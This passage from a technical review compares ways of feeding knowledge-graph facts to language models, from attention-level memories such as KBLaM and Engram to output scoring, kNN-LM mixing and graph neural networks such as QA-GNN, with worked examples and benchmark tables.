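| 1,000 | 78.2 | 94.7 | 9.5 | 98.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 78.0 | 1.2 | 93.2 |
| 40,000 | out of memory | 69.4 | out of memory | 88.9 |

Guessing a letter would be right about 4% of the time, so KBLaM had failed completely at 10,000 triples. Wang and colleagues had reported little loss of quality up to that size, though with a different language model, encoder and set of facts. With 100 triples, KBLaM gave the right letter 97.3% of the time, although more than half of the required triples were missing from its top ten in layer 25. The facts must have reached the answer through other layers, which again shows that attention weights are an unreliable measure of use.

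Yu and colleagues compared SR-KI with facts in the prompt only at 100 triples. They rated the objects with BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer is to the correct one and is 1 for a perfect match. Facts in the prompt scored 0.985, KBLaM 0.873 and SR-KI 0.855, so both kinds of injected facts led to less accurate answers. Facts in the prompt did worse on the letters, with 67.3% correct, but that model, unlike the other two, had not been trained on this unusual task.

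When the questions used other names for the same subject and relation, the score for text fell to 0.580, below SR-KI's 0.712. The sentence encoder probably helps SR-KI, because it gives similar vectors to expressions with similar meanings.

The additional loss also had a drawback. SR-KI was worse than KBLaM at refusing questions that no fact answered, and both got worse with larger memories. A plausible reason for SR-KI's weaker result is that the loss trains the model to single out a fact and gives it no target when no fact is relevant.

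### Storing keys and values without any training

A language model already computes keys and values for every sentence it processes. *Knowledge Capsules* (Ju, Weng and colleagues, 2026) stores these instead of training matrices to produce similar ones. It turns each triple into a short sentence such as "SFTSV infection causes fever" (SFTSV is a virus spread by ticks), runs the frozen model over it once, and saves the keys and values from all layers. Each entity also gets a sentence that introduces it. In each layer, a fact therefore takes up one key-value pair per token in its sentence, whereas in KBLaM it takes up only one pair.

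To answer a question, the system finds an entity in it and follows the graph's edges from that entity for several steps. It ranks the triples it finds by how well each one's source sentence fits the question. It then puts the stored keys and values of the best triples in front of those of the prompt, and adds their source sentences to the prompt as text.

Ju and colleagues compared this with four other set-ups. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and MedHopQA consists of questions about which drugs interact, with codes from the DrugBank database as answers.

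| Benchmark and model | No facts | Sentences as text | Sentences as keys and values | Graph search, text | Graph search, text and capsules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 20.0 | 41.0 | 14.0 | 44.0 | 49.0 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B | 34.0 | 63.0 | 17.0 | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.7 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral-7B | 30.8 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 38.3 | 40.8 |
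| MedHopQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| MedHopQA, Mistral-7B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 33.3 |

Of the results in these papers, the second and third columns of scores come closest to testing the same facts in two forms. Both set-ups search for sentences in the same way and differ only in how they give those sentences to the model. On the first two benchmarks, both models scored higher with the sentences as text than with no added facts, and lower with them as stored keys and values. One possible reason is that the model read each stored sentence on its own, without the question or the other sentences.

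The last two columns show what capsules add to text. Most of the gains are tiny: five more correct answers out of 100 on Natural Questions with Qwen, one out of 120 on HotpotQA and four out of 342 on MedHopQA. Only the gain of almost 20 points with Mistral on MedHopQA is clearly too large to be explained by chance. Ju and colleagues think the capsules help Mistral produce valid database codes on that dataset.

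Even that result doesn't show that vectors work better than words. The version without capsules had the original sentences in its prompt but not the triples, so the capsules added a second, shorter statement of each fact. The right comparison would put those short statements in the prompt, but the paper doesn't include it. The paper's ablation doesn't help either, because it describes the version without graph search as having stored keys and values but gives the scores of the text-only version.

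### Lookup tables for word sequences

In January 2026, DeepSeek published Engram, a memory with a different kind of content. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that transformers waste several layers recognising fixed expressions such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", which a simple lookup could identify at once.

Engram looks at the last two and the last three tokens of the text. A hash function, a fixed rule that converts any input into a number, turns each of these sequences into row numbers in large tables of learned vectors. Joining the vectors from those rows gives a single vector e. Two matrices produce a key k and a value v from e, and a gate controls how much of the value enters the hidden state h:

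α = σ(norm(h)·norm(k)/√d)

Here norm stands for normalisation and d is the length of h. The gate multiplies h with k, so it can measure directly how well the two fit, which the simple gate for retrieved triples cannot do. It has to be able to close because different word sequences can share a row and the same words can mean different things. A lookup takes the same amount of computation whatever the size of the table. Keeping a table with 100 billion weights outside the GPU slowed the model by less than 3%.

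Cheng and colleagues trained two models from scratch on the same 262 billion tokens. Each has 26.7 billion weights and uses 3.8 billion of them for any one token. The standard model has 72 experts, which are blocks of weights, and uses only a few of them for each token. The other model replaces 17 of these experts with an Engram table of 5.7 billion weights. The table raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 57.4% to 60.4%, and on the reasoning tasks of BBH from 50.9% to 55.9%. It made almost no difference on PopQA, which tests facts about less popular entities (19.2% and 19.4%). The table seems to help more by reducing the early layers' work than by storing facts.

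Unlike a knowledge graph, an Engram table also doesn't let people look up who directed *Blade Runner* or correct the answer. Its rows belong to word sequences, not triples, and training determines what they contain. *Memory Grafting* (Cheng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) fills the rows for three million common sequences with hidden states from a larger model instead of newly learned vectors. This raised the average over nine benchmarks from 52.4 with an ordinary Engram table to 53.9, but the model was again trained from scratch.

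Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Lngram*, convert hidden states into short binary codes and look up sequences of these codes, instead of sequences of words, in a table. They added a module with about 200 million weights to the frozen Qwen3-1.7B and trained it on 16 million examples about driving. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 55.7% on one driving exam and from 78.0% to 79.4% on another. Fine-tuning the whole model without the table gave 56.9% and 79.4%.

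Adding the new knowledge through the table lowered the model's average accuracy on five general benchmarks from 72.6% to 67.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 69.6%. The original weights were frozen and the table had only a small effect at the start of training, but this did not protect the model's general abilities, because the trained table changes hidden states in every text, including texts unrelated to driving.

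Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TF-Engram*, build their table without training its entries. They collect common phrases, such as "quantum field theory", from large bodies of text and store one vector from a sentence encoder for each. When a phrase occurs in the model's input, the system adds a resized version of its vector to the hidden state. This raised the small model Qwen3-0.6B's average score on ten benchmarks from 57.6 to 59.4, more than a trained add-on of the same size achieved. Each vector represents a phrase rather than a fact about it, so this is weak evidence for injecting triples.

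### What each system needs

All these methods require access to the model's internals, so they don't work with models that accept only text. They differ in how much training they need and in what it takes to add a fact.

| System | Training | Work for each new fact |
|---|---|---|
| Facts as text | None | Write it in the prompt |
| KBLaM | Added matrices, once | Encode two short strings |
| AtlasKV | Added matrices, once | Rewrite the relation, encode two strings and place the key in the tree |
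| SR-KI | Added matrices, in two stages | Encode two short strings |
| Knowledge Capsules | None | Run the model over one sentence and add an edge to the graph |
| Engram | The whole model and its table | Not possible for single facts |
| Lngram | The added table and its matrices | Train on further examples |
| TF-Engram | None for the table's entries | Encode a phrase, but not a triple |

The sentence encoders in this table are pretrained, and none of the systems that store triples trains its own. The work done on each triple still adds up in a large store. AtlasKV's rewriting step uses an average of 166 language-model tokens per triple, which would total 166 billion tokens for a billion triples if it didn't reuse relations it had already rewritten.

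## Scoring answers with a separate knowledge model

KBLaM and its successors work only if developers can reach the language model's attention layers. With an extrinsic scoring function, those layers stay as they are, and the system adds a separate graph model's rating of each answer option to the language model's own score:

f(a) = α · f_text(a) + β · f_graph(a)

Here, a is an answer option, f_text is the language model's score, f_graph is the graph model's score, and α and β are weights. The answer is the option with the highest total. Setting β to 0 restores the original model. A graph network can also output an answer score, but researchers usually train it together with the language model.

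### Rating a triple with TransE

TransE, the method behind ERNIE's entity vectors, offers the simplest rating. Since it trains the vectors of subject, relation and object so that h + r ≈ t, the distance by which a triple misses this target can serve as its score:

score = −‖h + r − t‖

Suppose "revolving door" has the vector (1, 2) and AtLocation has (3, −1). Their sum is (4, 1). If "bank" lies at (4, 1), the triple (revolving door, AtLocation, bank) gets the best possible score, 0. If "library" lies at (4, 2), its triple gets −1.

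This takes little computation, because each entity and relation needs only one vector. RESCAL, an older method that Oltramari and colleagues also tried, represents each relation by a matrix. With vectors of 100 numbers, training takes about 100 times as long per triple, and RESCAL did not scale to their graph of 5.95 million triples about driving scenes.

However, ConceptNet contains the AtLocation triple for library as well as for bank, so training pulls both places towards the same point, (4, 1). As TransE fits the graph better, its score separates the options less, which is the same problem we saw earlier when one key has several values.

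### Zhong and colleagues: direct and indirect relations

The scoring function in Oltramari's list comes from *Improving Question Answering by Commonsense-Based Pre-Training* by Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2018). They argue that a module trained inside a question-answering system learns only knowledge that overlaps with that system's training questions, and may not adapt to another task. They therefore trained their scorer on ConceptNet alone and combined it with systems for three benchmarks.

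The scorer represents each concept by two vectors joined end to end. A recurrent network computes the first from the concept's words, starting from GloVe word vectors, which were learned from ordinary text. The second is the sum of the vectors of the concept's neighbours in ConceptNet, each transformed by a matrix specific to its relation type. To score a pair of concepts, the scorer multiplies their joined vectors dimension by dimension and adds up the products.

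Zhong and colleagues trained two versions on different pairs:

- For direct relations, the positive examples are concepts that share an edge, such as "driving" and "a license". The negative examples are random pairs without an edge.
- For indirect relations, the positive examples are concepts with a common neighbour, such as "a car" and "getting to a destination", which both connect to "driving". The negative examples are random pairs that neither one nor two edges connect.

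In both cases, training pushes the score of a related pair above that of an unrelated pair by a margin of 0.1. The graph had 657,637 triples.

A question and an answer contain many concepts, so the system has to combine the ratings of many pairs. With E₁ for the concepts retrieved for the question and E₂ for those retrieved for the answer, the rating is

f_graph(a) = (1/|E₁|) Σ_x max_y f(x, y)

where x runs over E₁ and y over E₂. Each question concept finds its best match in the answer, and the system averages the results.

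In the revolving-door question, "revolving door" is directly related to all five places, so their ratings on it should be about equal. "Bank" rates higher on "security", but averaging weakens the effect. With ten question concepts, an advantage of 1 on "security" raises the overall rating of "bank" by only 0.1.

The score also ignores direction, because swapping the two concepts doesn't change the product. One science question asks why a plastic rod has a negative charge after someone rubs it with fur. ConceptNet relates electrons to negative charge, which favours the two options that mention electrons over the two that mention protons. In one of the electron options, the rod gains electrons from the fur, and in the other it gives them up to the air. A measure of relatedness doesn't distinguish gaining electrons from giving them up, so the choice between these two options depends on the text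 model.

The table gives accuracy on ARC Challenge (difficult school science questions), SemEval 2018 Task 11 (questions about everyday activities, with a passage and two options) and OpenBookQA (elementary science questions). TriAN is the text model that did best in the SemEval competition.

| Added to TriAN | SemEval | ARC | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.33 | 31.25 | 56.6 |
| Word co-occurrence score | 80.50 | 31.72 | 53.1 |
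| TransE score | 80.37 | 30.59 | 55.2 |
| Key-value memory | 80.59 | 30.49 | 54.6 |
| Direct and indirect scores | 81.80 | 33.39 | 58.0 |
| BERT | 86.27 | 35.18 | 70.6 |
| BERT, direct and indirect scores | 87.49 | 36.55 | 72.8 |

The scorer helped in every comparison, including those with BERT, so it meets the first condition for transfer. However, the gains are small. The 2.2-point gain on OpenBookQA equals 11 questions out of 500, and on ARC even the best of these systems scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

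Zhong and colleagues didn't test a scorer trained on scrambled knowledge, so the second condition remains open. Their scorer wasn't trained on the benchmarks' training questions, so it can't have learned what kind of answer they require, as Form B in the experiments of Duggal and colleagues probably did. That rules out one alternative explanation for the gain, but some of it may come from the GloVe vectors, which already place related words close together. Testing a scorer trained on randomly paired concepts would show how much ConceptNet adds.

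TransE and the key-value memory both lowered accuracy on two of the three benchmarks. This is one of the few comparisons of mechanisms from the list on the same questions, but the researchers don't describe how they set up the rival methods or chose α and β. If they added the co-occurrence score in the same way as their own, a weight of 0 would have kept OpenBookQA accuracy at 56.6, so the drop to 53.1 would mean that the weight was too high.

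### Choosing the weight

Suppose the language model scores "bank" 1.0 and "library" 1.3, so it would choose the wrong answer. The graph model rates them 0.9 and 0.2. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the totals are

bank: 1.0 + 0.5 · 0.9 = 1.45

library: 1.3 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 1.40

and bank wins. With β = 0.4, library wins by 1.38 to 1.36. The same ratings therefore correct the error or leave it in place, depending on a small change in the weight. The turning point is the gap between the language model's scores divided by the gap between the graph model's ratings:

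β = (1.3 − 1.0) / (0.9 − 0.2) ≈ 0.43

This number depends on the two scales. If the graph model's ratings were twice as large, the turning point would fall to about 0.21. Developers therefore have to choose the weight using questions kept out of both training and the final test, and choose it again whenever they replace either model.

Even a carefully chosen fixed weight can't suit every question. On another question, the language model might score the right answer 0.3 higher than a wrong one, while the graph model scores the wrong one 0.7 higher. Every weight that corrects the revolving-door question would give the wrong answer here. A fixed weight can only favour whichever case is more common, but a weight that depends on the question could in principle handle both.

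Zhong and colleagues found that most of their system's errors came from failing to pick out the most useful concept. For the question "Where was the table set", the system retrieved concepts that fit the option "On the coffee table" but were unrelated to the word "where". A high score based on irrelevant concepts looks the same as a justified one, so a better overall weight for the knowledge model's scores wouldn't fix these errors.

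### Mixing predictions of the next word

A model that writes text has no fixed list of options, but it does give every possible next token a probability. A second model can do the same, and the system can average the two. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, introduced a well-known version called kNN-LM. They ran a trained language model over a collection of text and stored one entry per token, with the model's vector for the preceding context as the key and the token itself as the value. To predict a word, kNN-LM finds the 1,024 stored contexts closest to the current one and lets their tokens vote, with closer contexts counting more. It then mixes the result with the language model's prediction:

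p(y) = λ · p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y)

Suppose the language model gives "library" a probability of 0.5 and "bank" 0.2, while the memory gives them 0.1 and 0.8. With a weight on the memory of λ = 0.25, "library" has the higher combined probability, 0.40 against 0.35. With λ = 0.65, "bank" does, 0.59 against 0.24. In Khandelwal's experiments, 0.25 worked best when the memory was built from the Wikipedia text that the model had trained on, and 0.65 worked best when a model trained on Wikipedia used a memory of books, which it predicted much less well.

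On the Wikipedia text, the memory lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training. On books, it lowered the Wikipedia model's perplexity from 34.84 to 20.47, although a model trained on books reached 11.89. The memory requires extra storage and search because it holds an entry for every token of the text.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, replaced the stored entries with a small transformer. They computed the kNN predictions once, then trained the transformer both to imitate them and to predict the actual next token. After training, the system runs without the stored entries. The small model reads the same text as the main model, and the system mixes their predictions with the same formula, using a weight tuned on validation data. The two models must share a tokenizer so that their probabilities refer to the same tokens.

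A memory with 124 million weights lowered the smallest GPT-2 model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 24.89 to 13.36, and the largest model's from 14.39 to 10.93. Continuing to train all of GPT-2's own weights on the same text gave 14.76 and 10.16, so the memory helped the smallest model more than further training did, but helped the largest model less. With a model of 1.5 billion weights, generating text took 1.28 times as long with a memory as without one, and 2.17 times as long with kNN-LM.

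In *Memory Decoder at Scale* (July 2026), Wei, Cao and colleagues trained memories with up to 6.9 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of general text. Attaching the largest one to Pythia-410M raised its average over 17 benchmarks from 29.86 to 37.34, slightly above the 37.24 of Pythia-12B, which has more weights than the pair combined. But the memory started from the weights of Pythia-6.9B, which scores 36.30 by itself, and then received as much training again. Most of the 37.34 probably comes from the memory, which is a complete language model.

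A more informative control replaced the memory with an ordinary language model that had the same size, training text and amount of computation. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3 on biology and law benchmarks.

| Attached model | Biology | Law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.82 | 32.67 |
| Ordinary language model | 11.31 | 37.98 |
| Memory | 20.02 | 41.91 |

The ordinary model achieved 43% of the memory's gain in biology and 57% in law. A large part of the benefit therefore comes from adding any second model trained on the right text, and the rest comes from training that model to imitate the kNN predictions.

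All three memories come from text, not from knowledge graphs. The formula would work just as well with a memory trained on triples written out as sentences, but these experiments don't include one. People can add or delete entries in a kNN-LM memory, as they can in a graph, but Memory Decoder gives up this advantage because each fact is spread over its weights, as in any language model.

Mixing probabilities also limits how much the memory can lower the probability of a false word. If the main model gives the word a probability of 0.8 and the memory gives it 0, giving the memory a weight of 0.25 still leaves the word at 0.6. The weight is the same for every token, whether or not the memory holds useful information. Wei and colleagues call this fixed weight a limitation and suggest one that depends on the context or on the model's confidence.

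### Reranking answers with Wikidata

A graph model can still rate a language model's free-form answers if the language model first produces several candidates. Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, tested this on Mintaka, a set of 20,000 questions. One question is which Marvel Cinematic Universe film has Chadwick Boseman in the title role. In their demonstration, the language model's first choice was "Daredevil", but the right answer is "Black Panther".

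For each candidate, their system finds the shortest paths in Wikidata from the entities in the question to the candidate. It combines these paths into a small graph, which it describes with a text version of the triples and with statistics such as the number of edges and how central the candidate is. A ranker scores the candidates from these descriptions and the text of the question and answer.

The table shows how often the top answer was right for candidates from an older model, T5-Large, and from Mistral-7B. In the last two rows, another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, ranks the candidates.

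| Ranking method | T5-Large | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 23.95 | 46.55 |
| Linear regression, graph statistics | 23.38 | 35.75 |
| Linear regression, question and answer text | 26.95 | 47.60 |
| Linear regression, text and graph statistics | 29.53 | 48.10 |
| Qwen, question and answer text | 41.41 | 50.97 |
| Qwen, text and triples | 39.33 | 50.42 |

Most of the improvement doesn't need the graph. The best ranker that Salnikov and colleagues trained, based on the small text model MPNet, raised T5-Large's accuracy to 36.63 using only the question and answer. Adding the triples as text raised it to 38.97, so the graph contributed about 2 of the 15 points gained. Qwen, used as the ranker, did better still without the graph, and adding the triples made it worse. The same happened with Mistral.

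The graph statistics did badly on their own partly because the trained rankers don't use the language model's probability for each answer. This is equivalent to setting α to 0 in the formula at the start of this section. Ignoring the probabilities does little harm when the model's original ranking is poor, as with T5-Large, but with Mistral it discards a good ranking. Adding the graph rating to the language model's score would avoid this.

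The wording of the triples also mattered. Salnikov and colleagues tried two neural networks that turn a graph into fluent sentences, but a plain list of triples worked better with MPNet. One of the networks wrote that the writer Louisa May Alcott and the fictional character Ramona Quimby are both men, although the triples gave their sex as female.

Reranking can't supply an answer that is missing from the candidates. Salnikov and colleagues also had to leave out yes-or-no and counting questions, because "yes" and "4" have no useful entries in Wikidata. They mention another approach, KGR, which checks statements in a language model's answer against a graph and revises the answer instead of choosing among several. But it may treat a true statement as an error if the graph lacks it.

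### What scoring at the output gains and loses

A separate scorer leaves the hidden states alone, so it avoids the kind of damage that Form B's extra normalisation caused. A bad scorer can still change right answers into wrong ones, but developers can see exactly which answers changed and switch the scorer off. They can also replace it without retraining the language model, but they have to choose the weight again.

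The method needs candidate answers to score. Multiple-choice questions supply them, but reranking requires a model that can produce several different answers. Because reranking uses only the text of those answers, it can work through a text-only interface. Mixing needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which many commercial services don't provide.

Rating finished answers also comes too late to help with intermediate steps. In the earlier question of who wrote the film that Ridley Scott directed, if the language model settles on the wrong film, it may list only that film's writers, and no rating can then recover the right writer. Mixing predictions word by word partly avoids this problem. If the memory makes the model write "Blade Runner" while working out the answer, those words become part of its input and influence the hidden states of everything that follows.

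## Graph convolutions over a retrieved subgraph

Zhong and colleagues' scorer adds up the transformed vectors of a concept's neighbours, which is one step of a graph convolution. A graph neural network (GNN) repeats this step, so that facts several edges apart can influence the same vector. Researchers usually run the GNN on the small graph that grounding retrieves for each answer option, and train it together with the language model.

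### One update by hand

The standard formula comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*:

H′ = σ(D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) H W)

H has one row for each node's vector, W is a learned matrix, and σ here stands for an activation function such as ReLU. The table A has a 1 for every two nodes that share an edge and a 0 for every two that don't. It also gives each node an edge to itself, so that the node keeps part of its own vector. D holds each node's number of edges, including that one. For a single node i, the formula amounts to

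h_i′ = σ(Σ_j h_j W / √(d_i d_j))

where j runs over the node itself and its neighbours, and d_i and d_j are their numbers of edges. The division keeps the vectors of well-connected nodes from growing too large. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) describes the step more simply as taking the average of the neighbours and then applying W and σ.

For the option "bank", grounding found two triples, which form a chain: revolving door – bank – security. Counting the edges to themselves, "bank" has three edges and the other two nodes have two each. Let the starting vectors be (1, 0, 0) for "revolving door", (0, 1, 0) for "bank" and (0, 0, 1) for "security", and let W leave vectors unchanged. The new vector for "bank" is then

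(1, 0, 0)/√6 + (0, 1, 0)/3 + (0, 0, 1)/√6 = (0.41, 0.33, 0.41)

so it now contains something of both neighbours. In the same step, "revolving door" becomes (0.50, 0.41, 0) and "security" becomes (0, 0.41, 0.50). The third number for "revolving door" is still 0, because it shares no edge with "security". A second layer applies the same formula to the new vectors, and "revolving door" becomes

(0.50, 0.41, 0)/2 + (0.41, 0.33, 0.41)/√6 = (0.42, 0.34, 0.17)

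The 0.17 is information about security that arrived through "bank". Each layer carries information across one edge, so after k layers a node's vector depends on all nodes within k steps and no others.

### A separate matrix for each relation

This formula would give the same result if ConceptNet listed "bank" and "security" as antonyms, because A records only that an edge exists. Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, therefore gave every relation r its own matrix W_r:

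h_i′ = σ(W₀h_i + Σ_r Σ_j W_r h_j / c_ir)

For each relation r, j runs over the neighbours that r connects to node i, and c_ir is usually the number of those neighbours. The reverse direction of a relation counts as a separate relation. Suppose that W₀ and the AtLocation matrix leave vectors unchanged, while the RelatedTo matrix halves them. From the same starting vectors, "bank" then becomes (1, 1, 0.5), so it contains half as much of "security" as of "revolving door".

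The drawback of this network, the R-GCN, is its size. With vectors of 200 numbers, each matrix has 40,000 weights, so 17 relations in two directions need 1.36 million weights per layer. Rare relations also have few examples for training their matrices. One remedy that Schlichtkrull and colleagues propose is to build all the matrices as different mixtures of a few shared ones.

Dividing by c_ir also discards the number of neighbours, since five identical neighbours under one relation give the same average as one. On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules, the R-GCN classified 73.23% of the test items correctly, while a baseline that used only the number of edges of each type at each node reached 77.94%. Schlichtkrull and colleagues suspect that the fixed division is partly responsible for the R-GCN's lower score and suggest replacing it with attention. On another dataset, AIFB, the R-GCN scored 95.83%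 and the baseline 55.55%.

### KagNet: convolutions, then attention over paths

*KagNet* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) connects a graph network to a language model. For each answer option, BERT summarises the question and the option in a vector s, which the graph network receives along with a graph from ConceptNet. KagNet builds this graph by searching for paths of up to three edges between each concept in the question and each concept in the option. It scores each path by multiplying TransE-style scores for its triples, then discards the lowest-scoring paths, keeping about two thirds.

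Two graph convolutions first update the concepts' vectors with context from their neighbours in the retrieved graph, ignoring the types and directions of the relations. The neighbours of "close", for example, help to show whether it means shutting a door or being near. A recurrent network then takes the relations into account by reading each path triple by triple, and turns the path into one vector. Attention blends the paths between each question concept and each option concept, and then blends these pairs of concepts. Both sets of weights depend on s. A final layer converts the result into a score between 0 and 1 for the option.

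In the revolving-door question, the option "bank" has two such pairs, (revolving door, bank) and (security, bank), each with a single path. The first level of attention therefore has no effect, and the second sets the weight of the RelatedTo triple relative to the AtLocation triple that all options share.

KagNet raised accuracy on the official CommonsenseQA test from 56.7% to 58.9%. To compare different versions, Lin and colleagues held out 1,241 training questions as their own test set, which most later papers on graph networks also use.

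| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT without a graph | 55.84 |
| KagNet | 57.16 |
| KagNet without graph convolutions | 56.11 |
| KagNet without attention over paths | 56.05 |
| KagNet without discarding paths | 55.27 |
| R-GCN in place of KagNet's module | 55.08 |

The convolutions add about one point of accuracy, or 13 questions. Filtering out bad paths adds more, and without the filter, using the graph lowers accuracy overall. The R-GCN also does worse than BERT alone, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its large number of weights.

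The gain almost disappeared with a better language model. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was trained on much more text, answered 77.47% of the official development questions correctly. KagNet with RoBERTa's vectors answered 77.56% correctly, one more question out of 1,221.

### QA-GNN: the question becomes a node

KagNet's convolutions do not use the question's wording. Adding "not" to a question leaves its graph unchanged, and Lin and colleagues list negation among their system's main weaknesses. *QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adding the question to the graph as a node z, which starts with RoBERTa's vector for the question and the option. The node is connected to every concept that either of them mentions, so messages can travel from the text to the concepts and back.

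The rest of the graph consists of these concepts and the nodes that link two of them in two steps. Many of the nodes, such as the paper's examples "river bank" and "holiday", are irrelevant. To find the relevant ones, the system gives RoBERTa the question and the option followed by a node's name, and RoBERTa estimates how probable that name is. The system keeps the 200 highest-scoring nodes and also gives their scores to the graph network as an input.

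Each of the network's five layers updates a node t by

h_t′ = h_t + f(Σ_s α_st m_st)

where s runs over t and its neighbours, and f is a small neural network. The message m_st depends on the sender's vector, the relation, and whether each node comes from the question, the option or neither. The relation enters as a vector instead of a matrix, so the same weights serve all relations. The attention weight α_st also takes the relevance scores into account. For each sender, the weights over all the nodes it sends to add up to 1. A node with many neighbours can therefore receive a larger total, so this network can register the number of edges more easily than an R-GCN that averages them.

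The final layer scores the option using RoBERTa's original vector, the updated vector of z and a summary of the other nodes. No information from the graph enters RoBERTa's hidden states, although training adjusts the weights of both RoBERTa and the graph network.

On the test set of 1,241 questions, accuracy rose from 68.69% for RoBERTa alone to 73.41%. Yasunaga and colleagues then changed one part at a time and measured accuracy on the development questions, where RoBERTa alone scored 73.07%.

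| Version of QA-GNN | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 76.54 |
| No edges between z and the concepts | 74.81 |
| Edges between z and all nodes | 76.38 |
| No relevance scores | 75.56 |
| RoBERTa's vector for each node instead of its score | 76.31 |
| No node types | 75.41 |
| No relation types | 75.61 |

Removing the edges from the question node halves QA-GNN's advantage over RoBERTa. Relevance scoring adds another point of accuracy, and two points (from 71.5% to 73.5%) on test questions that mention more than ten concepts. These differences are well above the variation between training runs, whose standard deviation is 0.21 for the complete system. The most surprising result is in the last row, where the network can no longer distinguish AtLocation from UsedFor but still keeps almost three quarters of its advantage, so most of the gain can't depend on the relation types in the triples.

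Information spreads one edge per layer, so with five layers, as Yasunaga and colleagues explain, a message can leave z, take three steps through the graph and return to z. Models with other numbers of layers scored between 75.06% and 76.34%.

QA-GNN also improved on questions with negation words, from 54.2% to 58.8%, while KagNet stayed at 54.2%. Without the edges from z, QA-GNN scored 55.1%. Asked what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair, RoBERTa chose "hair brush" and QA-GNN chose "art supply". QA-GNN switched to "hair brush" when the researchers deleted the "not", but it failed on a double negation.

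### GreaseLM: an exchange at several layers

In QA-GNN, the text reaches the graph as one finished vector. Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues (2022), in *GREASELM*, instead let text and graph exchange information while the language model is still processing the text. They add a special token to the text and a special node to the graph, and connect this node to the concepts that the text mentions. The first 19 of RoBERTa's 24 layers process the text alone. Each of the last five works alongside one layer of a graph network similar to QA-GNN's. After each of these five steps, a small neural network mixes the token's hidden state h with the node's vector e:

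[h′; e′] = MLP([h; e])

The other tokens and nodes are left out of the mixing and receive its result one layer later, when the tokens attend to the special token and the concepts receive messages from the special node. For the revolving-door question, the special node could collect information from "bank" and "security" in the first joint layer. The mixing step would pass it to the special token, and the word "door" could attend to that token in the second layer. All the knowledge has to pass through a single vector at each layer. At the end, GreaseLM scores the option from the special token, the special node and a summary of the graph.

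GreaseLM scored 78.5% on the development questions. Without the mixing steps it scored 76.5%, the same as QA-GNN. Mixing in every other layer didn't help (76.3%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that skipping layers may prevent the model from learning consistent representations, but the benefit of mixing could also be fragile. On the test questions, GreaseLM's lead over QA-GNN shrank to 0.8 points (74.2% against 73.4%), about the size of the variation between QA-GNN's training runs.

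Zhang and colleagues expected deeper exchange between the language model and the graph network to help most with complicated wording. On the 83 development questions with a negation word, GreaseLM scored 69.9% and QA-GNN 66.2%, a difference of three questions.

### A counter with 3,000 weights

In *GNN is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked what such networks do with the graph. They examined KagNet, QA-GNN and MHGRN, a network that passes messages along paths of several edges. They pruned the networks with sparse variational dropout, which adds random noise to every weight during training and learns how much noise each weight can tolerate. If a weight can tolerate so much noise that its value hardly matters, the method sets it to zero. The share of weights that remain in a layer indicates how much the network depends on that layer.

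Pruning didn't hurt any of the three networks. KagNet improved from 69.01% to 70.48%, and QA-GNN from 73.41% to 73.57%. In all three, pruning almost entirely removed the layers that process the concepts' initial vectors, so the networks didn't need information about which concepts the nodes stood for. It also removed QA-GNN's layer for relevance scores, although those scores had added a point in the original ablation. The system still used the scores to select its 200 nodes. The edge encoder, which takes the relation and the types of the two nodes as input, resisted pruning.

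Wang and colleagues then built a network from the parts that had survived, the Graph Soft Counter. A small neural network looks at each edge's relation and at whether its two ends come from the question, the option or elsewhere. From this it computes a single number between 0 and 1, which serves as the edge's weight. Two further layers without any trained weights add up these numbers:

- Each edge adds the current value of the node it starts from to its own value. All nodes start at 0.
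- Each node's new value is the sum of the values on its incoming edges.

After two rounds, the value of the question node is the graph's score for the option, and the system adds it to RoBERTa's score. In the version that worked best, the graph contains only concepts from the question and the option, each connected to the question node by an edge. Working through the two rounds shows that the final value is then the sum of all edge weights. The counter is therefore again an extrinsic scoring function like that of Zhong and colleagues, except that it trains together with the language model.

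In the revolving-door question, a plain count of the retrieved triples ties, because "bank" and "department store" have two each and the other options have one. Suppose that the counter has learned weights of 1.0 for AtLocation, 0.5 for RelatedTo and 0.2 for IsA. Leaving aside the edges of the question node, and counting each triple in one direction only, the scores are

bank: 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5

department store: 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2

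library, mall, New York: 1.0

and "bank" wins. The counter doesn't need to know what a bank is. If somebody renamed all the concepts and kept the edges, the scores would stay the same.

Wang and colleagues also tried a "hard" counter, which counts how often each combination of relation and node types occurs and feeds the counts to a small neural network. The table gives accuracy on the 1,241 CommonsenseQA test questions and on OpenBookQA, both with RoBERTa as the language model.

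| Graph module | Trained weights | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.69 | 64.80 |
| KagNet | 700,000 | 69.01 | – |
| MHGRN | 547,000 | 71.11 | 66.85 |
| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.41 | 67.80 |
| Hard counter, single edges | – | 73.62 | – |
| Hard counter, up to two edges | – | 74.13 | – |
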